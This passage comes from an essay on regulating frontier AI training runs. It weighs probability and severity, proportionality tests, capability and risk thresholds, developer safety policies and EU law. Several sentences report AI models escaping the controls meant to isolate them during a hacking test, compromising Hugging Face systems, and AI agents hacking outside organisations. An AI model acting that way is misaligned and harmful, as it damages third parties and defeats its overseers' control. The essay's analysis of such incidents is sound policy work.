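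Economists and statisticians would usually multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The total is the *expected value*, or the expected risk if one counts only harms. For example, a 30% chance of losing 1,000 units and a 70% chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of 300 units (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026, *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*).

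Expected value properly accounts for the size of a harm. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million deaths counts as 100 expected deaths, and a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 10,000. But Gasiola and colleagues point out that if the probability is low enough, even an extreme harm can count as a minimal risk. It is reasonable to go ahead despite a sufficiently improbable disaster if the probability is known, but the probability is rarely known for the harms people fear most from frontier models.

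For example, a developer might expect plan B to save 1,000 lives through better medicine, while critics fear that it could contribute to a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected deaths equal the lives saved if the probability of the pandemic is 1 in 10,000. If one expert puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the expected deaths are 10,000 and 10 respectively, so the training run is unjustified on the first estimate and easily justified on the second. There is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics to check either estimate against.

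Gasiola and colleagues show that part of the disagreement can come from how people define and estimate a probability. A model may be very unlikely to cause serious harm in any one conversation but likely to do so at least once in a year. If the chance is one in a billion per conversation and people hold a billion conversations, the chance of at least one such harm is about 63%.

Statisticians also disagree about events that have never happened. A *frequentist*, who estimates a probability from how often something has occurred, might put the probability of such an event at zero. A *Bayesian* starts from a prior estimate and revises it as evidence comes in, so the answer stays above zero. A cautious regulator could use the highest probability that the data reasonably allow. If testers simulate 1,000 attempts to use a model for an attack and all of them fail, the simplest estimate of the success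 rate is zero, but the data are compatible with a rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. If a successful attack would kill 10 million people, the expected harm of a real attempt would be zero deaths using the first rate and about 30,000 using the second.

A developer free to choose among these methods can pick the one that makes its model look safest. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking", and note that a developer using frequentist methods even benefits from collecting less data. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations. A regulator could then see whether the case for a training run depended on a single favourable assumption, though not which estimate was right.

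### Severity first, and Alexy's formula in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but does not explain how to combine them. According to Gasiola and colleagues, neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines provide a method. They read the Act as calling for two rounds of balancing, one weighing possible harm to people's rights against the system's purpose, and the other weighing the remaining risk against the burden that regulation would place on companies and authorities.

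Whether the Act allows emotion recognition at work depends on the system's purpose. The Act bans these systems because they threaten workers' rights but allows them for medical or safety reasons, even though a system used for those reasons may intrude just as much.

Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act considers severity before probability. It bans certain practices however improbable the harm in a given case, and takes probability into account mainly afterwards, for instance when a company tries to show that its system poses no significant risk. A regulator following this order would first identify the training runs that could cause extreme harm, and only then spend money on estimating how likely that harm is. This is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a rare disaster, but it mostly helps the regulator choose which runs to examine. The regulator still has to decide how much benefit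 is enough to justify the risk.

Some researchers propose using Alexy's formula to place systems in the Act's risk categories. They would first describe a risk using a scheme from climate science, which covers the source of the danger, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability, and any measures already in place. They would then divide the burden that a category's rules place on the system's purpose by the importance of what those rules protect. A result below 1 would suggest the rules are too mild, and a result above 4 would suggest they are too strict.

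The upper limit of 4 lets the burden exceed the protection by a wide margin. It comes from safety law, where a company may have to pay for a precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If a regulator applied that margin to plan B, a ban would be acceptable even in the bottom row of the table, where W is 2 and the run could go ahead under Alexy's formula. Lawmakers could therefore favour caution by moving the point at which the developer wins, without changing any of the grades.

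### Grading the evidence: 153 biology novices

Frontier developers and governments regard AI help with biological weapons as one of the most important dangers to study, and researchers have tested part of this danger directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

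Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer could cite this result to argue that the evidence of biological harm ranks only as "not evidently false" on Alexy's scale, a rating that would allow plan B.

But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

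How much that range matters depends on how likely an attack is without AI. If the chance of a novice causing a pandemic that killed 10 million people were 1 in 10,000, and AI multiplied it by 1.4, AI would add about 400 expected deaths. At the top of the range it would add about 1,600, and at the bottom it would prevent about 260. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and a laboratory trial cannot measure the real one.

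*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger effect. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible, since a model may help someone plan an experiment but not keep cells alive. Hong and colleagues also suggest that trained people may benefit more from AI because they can recognise its mistakes, and they warn against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate.

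All of this concerns existing models, but plan B is for a new one. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so a regulator deciding on a run in December 2026 would have to guess how much the new model would improve on them. "Plausible" seems the fairest grade for the evidence of biological harm. If the other grades stay the same, the result is a tie, and the decision would depend on the legal default.

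### Cryptography: one ability on both sides

Some abilities count as both gains and harms. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Researchers came across them while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics of these methods, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and are absent from the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

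The ability to find such a weakness lets defenders replace a broken system before criminals exploit it. It would also let criminals read private messages or forge signatures, depending on which system is weak. A regulator cannot classify this ability as a gain or a harm without knowing who will use it first and how long the repair will take. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

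The balance of gain and harm from finding a security flaw depends partly on whether the flawed system is already in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used an AI model to find a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The discovery was almost entirely a gain, because the attack affected no system in use and people could learn of the flaw before they relied on the method. When the same skill is used to find a flaw in a system that millions of people already use, it creates a dangerous period between discovery and repair.

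US officials assessed the December threat differently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a newsletter article, compares two US notices of 2 December. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. The agency also issued its own notice, which described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both may be correct, since a weakness that only a powerful state could exploit might endanger military secrets long before it endangers online shopping. But one official could reasonably rate the harm as moderate and another as serious, which would halve W.

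The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that such discoveries should be welcome because cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, since adversaries may make the same discoveries. If adversaries will find a weakness anyway, finding it first is worth more and does less additional harm. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it also depends on predicting what others will do.

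The argument also supports research more strongly than release. Researchers inside a company can look for weaknesses and warn the people who need to repair them. Selling the same ability to everyone creates more possible attackers and might do little to help defenders who have already been warned. The companies seem to accept this distinction, since they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. A regulator weighing a training run should therefore assess the model together with the planned conditions of access, and require a new assessment if the developer later relaxes them.

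### Do gains and harms share a scale?

Many legal scholars doubt that anyone can weigh such different things. Philosophers call two values *incommensurable* if there is no common scale on which to measure them. Alexy quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote that weighing takes place "either arbitrarily or unreflectively" because it lacks rational standards. Tsakyrakis (2008), in *Proportionality*, calls the method a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity" and wants courts to address the moral questions directly. In *Total Freedom*, Tsakyrakis adds that balancing places human rights on a par with other interests and so loses what is distinctive about them. Grégoire Webber, in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009), also disputes that a common measure exists.

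Alexy's reply draws on a case against the satirical magazine *Titanic*. The magazine had called a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born Murderer", and later used a demeaning word for his disability. A lower court ordered it to pay 12,000 Deutschmarks. The Constitutional Court regarded the payment as a serious interference with free expression. It thought the first insult, part of a series of jokes about people's names, harmed the officer moderately at most, so the payment for it was excessive. The second insult humiliated and seriously harmed him, so the court let that part of the award stand.

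An insult and a sum of money have no common unit, but Alexy argues that the court did not need one, because it compared how much each mattered constitutionally on a rough scale. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, gave a similar answer in his 2012 book on proportionality, where the common measure is the social importance of the benefit gained and of the harm prevented. The legal scholar Mattias Kumm thinks the main purpose of proportionality is to make public authorities give reasons that people can examine and dispute, so it can be useful even if it never produces a measurement. Law and Other Things' *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review* concedes to Tsakyrakis that some kinds of balancing are objectionable, but denies that proportionality requires them.

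The objection affects some parts of a training decision much more than others. If a model might save lives through new medicines and cost lives through a pandemic, both sides can be measured in lives, and the difficulty is estimating how many. Comparing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a loss of privacy is much harder. Expressing both in money does not solve this. As Gasiola and colleagues report, the Commission decided it could not express the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights in money, although an EU court has awarded a person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data.

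Alexy's answer also relies on a shared constitution. An EU regulator could use the Charter of Fundamental Rights as its point of view, but a frontier model may endanger people who live under other constitutions or under none that protects them. The regulator would then be applying a European ranking of values to a worldwide risk. But a regulator that refused to compare the two sides would still have to allow or forbid the training run, and either decision would put one side first.

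*Alexy's Theory of Proportionality* warns that people could choose the numbers to reach the result they want, which is the critics' most damaging point. If the evidence and abstract weights are equal, the choice of numbers makes no difference, because serious outweighs moderate on any scale. The choice matters once the grades are multiplied by the reliability of the evidence, because the result then depends on how much worse serious is than moderate. If the three grades had the values 1, 10 and 15 instead of 1, 2 and 4, plan B with plausible evidence of harm would score 10 / (15 × ½), or about 1.33, instead of 1. The run would then go ahead rather than being tied, even though the judgments about gains, harms and evidence were the same.

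No good argument favours one set of numbers over the other, and evidence about frontier models is usually uncertain. *On Apples and Oranges* describes a moderate position between radical scepticism and radical optimism about balancing. A regulator who took that position could ask the developer to give and justify each grade, and could publish its own, without treating the final quotient as decisive. Outsiders could then see whether a permit depended on doubts about the harm or on enthusiasm about the benefits.

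### Who gains and who bears the risk?

Both methods add up benefits and harms without distinguishing who receives them. They would therefore give the same total for any two training runs that are each expected to save 1,000 lives and cause 100 deaths. In one run, the people at risk might be the patients who will receive the new medicine, which resembles an operation that a patient might accept. In the other, they might live in countries where nobody will sell the medicine, so the run puts them at risk to improve other people's health.

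Much of the gain from a frontier model goes to the developer's investors and customers, while a pandemic or power grid failure caused by the model could harm people who have never used AI. The developer cannot promise to compensate everyone harmed, because 10 million deaths at €1 million each would cost €10 trillion, more than any company could pay. A developer that weighs only its own possible losses will therefore underestimate the harm, even if its probabilities are correct.

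The risk from the December weaknesses is also uneven. The Rupture Brief notes that two AI companies and the officials they consult know where the cryptography fails. The companies can use that knowledge to start replacing their own systems. A small hospital knows only that some widely used algorithm is weak, and will probably have to wait for its software suppliers. The secrecy also protects the hospital, because attackers have not learned which algorithm to study, but the hospital had no part in deciding how much to disclose or when.

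The legitimate-interest test captures more of these differences than a simple total does, because it compares the company's interest with the rights of particular people. In *SCHUFA*, for example, two people's rights outweighed a benefit to lenders across Germany. A law on training runs could do the same by requiring a separate assessment for each main group, such as customers, patients, workers and people who will never use the model.

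For plan B, people who will never use the model might lose only a little if the regulator forbids the run (I₁ = 1), but they face the same serious harm if it goes ahead. With the other grades as before, W for them is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the evidence, so the case for the run never outweighs the case against it. This should not amount to a veto, since power stations are allowed even though they endanger neighbours who buy their electricity elsewhere. The regulator could instead make the permit conditional on measures that protect this group in particular. For example, the developer might have to give free access to the vaccine researchers and security teams who would defend them before selling the model to anyone else.

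## Would fixed risk limits work better than balancing?

If a regulator weighs gains against harms, a big enough gain can justify almost any risk. The main alternative is to set a risk limit before anyone plans the training run and apply it however useful the model might be. Most frontier developers' safety policies started from this idea, and EU law uses such limits to protect fundamental rights and control radiation.

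### Thresholds for computing power, capability and risk

A limit on frontier AI must be set on something measurable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) gave the first full account of the options and what each is good for.

A *compute threshold* is set at a certain number of training calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order required reports to the government above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

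A *capability threshold* is defined by something a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Testers can check for this ability, but the danger also depends on who can use the model and how well society has prepared.

A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. For each plant, Britain's nuclear regulator regards a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

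For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace how a capability could lead to harm, for instance from laboratory advice to a working weapon to deaths, and estimate how capable a model would have to be before the risk passed the limit. Reaching that level of capability triggers safeguards or a halt. The threshold should still inform the decision without settling it, because estimates of the risk from frontier AI are so unreliable.

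A risk threshold therefore does not avoid the problem of unknown probabilities. Suppose the law forbids any run with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. It would forbid plan B if the regulator accepted the expert estimate of 1 in 1,000, and allow it if the regulator accepted the estimate of 1 in a million. The regulator no longer has to compare a pandemic with new medicines, but still has to know which expert is right.

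Setting the risk limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to see the estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate, for example, the chance that terrorists acquire a pathogen and the chance that they manage to release it. No single assessor can then easily steer the final figure.

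Somebody also has to choose the limit. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries. This is difficult for frontier AI because no other industry offers clearly comparable benefits, so whoever sets the limit may need to do a cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators tried something like this when they worked out how much benefit should offset one death, measuring benefit by airline revenues. Revenue could understate the benefits of AI, since a mathematical proof may earn a developer almost nothing. With a fixed limit, then, someone other than the developer does much of the balancing in advance, which is an advantage if that person is less eager to start the training run.

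### What developers now promise

In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause development if the matching safeguards were not ready. Many developers adopted some version of this. In the policy that METR reviewed in December 2025, for example, Meta committed to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

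Anthropic has since moved away from this approach. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026. One executive justified this by saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

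Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, still lists capability thresholds and the safety arguments that developers should be able to make at each. These are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. It commits to delaying development in two situations, both concerning models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

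- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their safety.

The two commitments do not cover the situation that seems most likely to cause trouble, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases they do not cover.

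The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If the argument relies heavily on the dangers that rivals' models pose anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic has in effect replaced a fixed limit with something close to the legitimate-interest test, since the company weighs its own case and writes down the result. It publishes more than the GDPR requires of a controller. But its policy has no necessity step, so Anthropic does not have to show that a less dangerous model would fail to deliver the same benefits. The policy also sets no standard for how large the benefits must be.

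OpenAI's policies rely more on thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a dangerous capability at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A capability at the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The company's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group.

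OpenAI applied the framework in the summer of 2026. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that, during a test of hacking ability, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also found early signs that Astra, a model in development, might have a Critical ability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human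 guidance.

This is better evidence of restraint prompted by a model's capabilities than anything in the GDPR cases, where no regulator slowed a training run because of what the model might be able to do. But the threshold was only part of the reason. The Hugging Face incident would have been alarming under any policy, and OpenAI concluded that it needed safeguards beyond those in its framework. It also decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

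Google once promised, in its 2018 AI principles, to proceed despite a material risk of harm only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call this balancing rule a very vague risk threshold, because so much depends on how Google applies it.

### How the EU Code of Practice decides what is acceptable

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models are asked to define *risk tiers* for each major danger. In the passage that METR quotes, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A developer must therefore always state in writing what the next worrying level would be.

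The developer must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin to allow for weak tests and abilities that emerge later. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of disaster, and it does not require the developer to show that the model will do any good.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published partly to comply with the Code, is an example of this approach. Its definition of severe harm includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI compares the model with the framework's risk tiers, considers the risk that remains after safeguards, and records why it finds that risk acceptable and what could change the conclusion. It does not consider the model's benefits in this procedure, so a model that cured diseases would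 face the same tiers as one that wrote advertisements.

The limits are much firmer for some dangers than for others. OpenAI has detailed tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. It has none yet for harmful manipulation, and it describes most of its tiers for loss of human control as exploratory. A developer that cannot define a limit for a danger has to rely on judgment, even if it calls its policy a set of fixed limits.

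### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a law that takes away the *essence* of a right is invalid however much it achieves. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about American surveillance of data that Facebook had transferred from Europe, the Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it had found that storing records of who called whom, and when, did not compromise that essence. It therefore weighed the interference, and still struck the law down as disproportionate.

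The Court has rarely found a violation of the essence of a right. One could also object that it had to judge how serious each kind of surveillance was before deciding where the essence begins, and judging seriousness is half of balancing.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a firmer limit in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. It held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, however many would be saved, because this would treat the passengers as mere objects and violate their dignity.

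The German case concerned the deliberate killing of particular people, so its reasoning does not directly apply to a training run that might cause a pandemic. The developer creates a small chance of killing people nobody can identify in advance. If the right to life forbade every such chance, it would also forbid power stations and road traffic. Rights law gives a good reason to have some limits that apply regardless of benefits, but it does not set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

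The AI Act also bans certain practices outright, including some forms of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and treats them badly in unrelated areas of life. A company cannot avoid the ban by showing that its scores are useful. But these bans concern what people do with AI, and the Act sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data lies between an absolute limit and a balancing test, because Article 9 lists ten exceptions, including explicit consent, medical care, and data that the person has manifestly made public. The legislature weighed the competing interests when it wrote the list, so a company whose project is beneficial but fits none of the exceptions cannot argue for one of its own.

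AI training has already led the Board to read that ban leniently and the Council to propose amending it. Legislators would probably face similar pressure to loosen any limit that stopped frontier training altogether.

### Radiation protection combines both methods

People who work with radiation have used limits and balancing together for decades. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, set out the current system in 2007, and an EU directive of 2013 makes it law in the member states. It has three principles:

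- *Justification*: a new type of practice must do more good than harm. Authorities decide this before anyone adopts the practice, and reconsider when important new evidence appears.
- *Optimisation*: everyone responsible must keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
- *Dose limits*: no member of the public may receive more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated practices together. The usual limit for workers is 20.

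Suppose a factory wants to check its welds with a radioactive source, and the authority accepts that safe welds are worth some exposure. If the best shielding available would still expose a worker to 25 millisieverts a year, which is over the limit, the factory cannot normally go ahead, however valuable the welds are. If the dose would be 15, which is under the limit, the factory must still install a cheap screen that would cut the dose to 5.

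In radiation protection, justification resembles the purpose and balancing steps of the legitimate-interest test, and optimisation resembles necessity. The test has no equivalent of the dose limit, which protects each worker from bearing too much risk for other people's benefit. Patients are exempt from dose limits because they benefit from their own X-rays. The same reasoning would support limits on a model whose risks fall on people who will never use it.

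A limit on each person's risk would not be enough for frontier AI, though. If a training run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that killed 10 million of the world's 8 billion people, the average person's chance of dying from it would be about 1 in 800,000. That is only slightly above the yearly limit of 1 in a million that many regulators use for individuals, although the expected number of deaths is 10,000. If the chance of the pandemic were 1 in 10,000, the run would easily meet the limit. Regulators of dangerous industries therefore often set separate, stricter limits for single events that kill many people, and a law on training runs would need them too.

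The dose limit for the public also covers all regulated sources together, so ten factories cannot each give a neighbour the full millisievert. A law on training would need a similar limit on the total risk from all runs. Ten runs a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, together create a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000.

The comparison with radiation limits is weakest on measurement. A worker can wear a badge that records the radiation dose, and studies of atomic bomb survivors and others have given experts a rough idea of the effects. On the usual assumptions, 1 millisievert adds about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer. Experts still disagree about very small doses, and in May 2025 a US executive order required the country's nuclear regulator to reconsider the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard. No instrument directly measures the danger of an AI model, so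 a regulator would have to use capability tests as a substitute.

### Precaution when the evidence is incomplete

When nobody can measure a danger well, the *precautionary principle* in EU law allows authorities to act before scientists have proved a risk. The EU's founding treaties prescribe the principle for environmental policy, and the courts also apply it to health.

The leading example is *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002). The EU had banned an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to humans. Its own scientific committee did not think the evidence justified a ban. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban anyway, because the authorities had other serious evidence of a danger. But it said that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or demand that a product carry no risk at all.

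Developers and regulators would thus be under similar rules. An authority cannot rely on a hypothetical danger under the precautionary principle, just as a company cannot rely on a hypothetical interest under the GDPR. For plan B, the two studies of novices probably provide enough evidence to treat the biological danger as more than hypothetical. A claim that a model could cause some entirely unknown catastrophe might be too hypothetical.

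The European Commission's guidance on the precautionary principle (2000) requires measures to be proportionate and to weigh the drawbacks of acting and of doing nothing, so the principle is not a fixed limit. Its main effect is to decide who bears the burden of missing evidence, since authorities may require a producer to supply it. OpenAI has sometimes put this burden on itself by treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out.

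The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because inaction has risks too. Refusing plan B might prevent a pandemic, or it might let 1,000 people die whom better medicine would have saved. Sunstein accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends precaution under similarly narrow conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006): reliable probabilities are missing, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option. The last condition is doubtful if the model might produce a cure, since patients would care a great deal about that. It is much more plausible if the safe option is to delay the same training run by three months to work on safeguards, and the main loss is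 the developer's lead over a rival.

### Rewriting the limit or arguing about the balance

A company can change a limit it finds inconvenient, as Anthropic did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. But they could criticise Anthropic because it had promised something definite. A company that has only promised to weigh benefits against risks can nearly always claim to have kept its word. It could even choose numbers for Alexy's scale so that what would have been a tie comes out as permission.

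Developers also have honest reasons to change limits. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought its original threshold was dangerous enough to require them. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that this threshold has been hard to define. If a law had fixed the 2023 limits, some developers would have spent money on safeguards against the wrong danger.

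Competition also leads companies to abandon limits, much more so when one company adopts a limit alone than when the limit binds them all. OpenAI now wants shared limits, under which developers would show at each successive threshold that their safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not yet specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

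A law could combine fixed risk limits with balancing, much as radiation protection does. Computing power would determine which planned training runs need a full assessment. A public authority would set a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe, for each run and for all developers together, and translate it into capability thresholds that testers can check. A run that exceeded the ceiling would have to stop or change, whatever its benefits, and a run below it would still have to pass the purpose, necessity and balancing steps. The authority could lower the ceiling immediately on new evidence, but before raising it would have to publish its reasons and wait some months, so that a developer could not obtain a looser limit during a run.

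The four plans from the necessity step show what a ceiling on expected harm would add. Their expected harms were 10 for the full run, 6 with filtered data, 4 with filtered data and a three-month wait, and 1 for several narrow models. With no ceiling and a five-point allowance for lost capability, the developer could take plan B, the filtered run, to the balancing step. A ceiling of 5 would rule out B before anyone weighed its benefits, so the developer would have to add the three-month wait. A ceiling of 8 would change nothing, because it would exclude only the full run, which the necessity step had already rejected.

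## Who would apply the test, and could they stop a training run?

Somebody has to apply both the three-part test and a ceiling on risk. Under the GDPR, the company applies the test first, and a regulator or judge may check the result later. A regulator can ban the use of personal data, which may stop a training run that depends on that data. But no known EU or US law lets an authority refuse a training run because of what the finished model might be able to do.

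### From the company's own file to the regulator

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to follow the data protection principles and to be able to prove that it does. If a law placed the same duty on developers, a developer that started a training run without a written assessment would break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless. The developer would have to write down its purpose, the alternatives it rejected, how much each would have reduced the model's capability, and its evidence for the expected gains and harms.

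A company can fill in such a document without thinking hard about danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. The paper recommends that companies record the trade-offs they made between risks, and why. Publishing the document would also help. The GDPR does not require this, but the EDPB tells regulators to consider whether a company that deploys an AI model has published its balancing test.

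Article 35 requires a fuller *impact assessment* before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to "natural persons", which could mean anyone. The controller assesses necessity, proportionality, risks and safeguards, and reviews the assessment when the risk changes. But the assessment has to cover only the risks to data subjects, so a law on training runs would have to extend it to all affected people.

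Article 36 comes closest to requiring a permit. If the impact assessment shows a high risk that the planned safeguards do not sufficiently reduce, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has eight weeks to reply, can take six more if the plan is complex, and can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. If it thinks the plan would break the law, it gives written advice and may use any of its powers, including the power to impose a ban.

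Fourteen weeks would be tolerable for a training run, because developers plan these runs long in advance. The weak point is that a controller doesn't have to consult anyone if it believes its own safeguards are good enough, so the most overconfident developers would escape review. A law could instead require consultation above a certain amount of planned computing power. The AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold, which can be before training begins. However, the developer does not have to wait for an answer.

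Data protection regulators would be an odd choice to apply the test. Privacy World points out that the Board's draft on scraping already makes the balancing test depend partly on copyright questions that civil courts normally decide and that regulators lack the evidence to answer. Virology and computer security are even further from their expertise. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, seems better placed. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from a developer and restrict or withdraw its model on the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents.

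### Why one person's objection is not enough

The right to object under Article 21 is useful because a company can often separate one person's data from everyone else's, at least before training, but removing that data does not protect the person from the dangers of the model. Suppose a training set contains data about a billion people and a million of them object. The developer removes the data about those people, 0.1% of the total, and trains practically the same model. If the model later helps someone start a pandemic, the objectors are as exposed as everybody else, including people who could not object because the training set contained no data about them.

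A stronger individual right would not solve the problem. If one objection could stop a training run, every person on Earth would have a veto, and a single opponent could keep a new medicine from patients waiting for it. If objections could never stop a run, the right would not protect people from the model's effects.

Data protection law has some collective procedures. Under Article 35, a controller must seek the views of data subjects or their representatives where appropriate. Under Article 80, people can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf, and member states may let such organisations act without being asked. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted that a German consumer federation could sue without first identifying a particular person whose data Meta had misused. The consumer association in Cologne lost its case against Meta, but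 got a ruling four days before the planned start of training.

For a training run, the law could appoint a public advocate with the right to read the developer's confidential file, commission tests and appeal against a permit. One advocate might not be enough, because patients may want the run to go ahead while people who will never use the model bear a risk without an obvious gain. Representing people in other countries is even harder. A European consumer group has no mandate from a farmer in Bolivia, whom a pandemic would also reach, so the law would have to require somebody to argue for people outside Europe.

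### What can be known before, during and after training

An authority has the most control over a training run before it begins, when it knows least about the result. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma for technology in general in 1980. Reviews at several stages would reduce the problem for AI.

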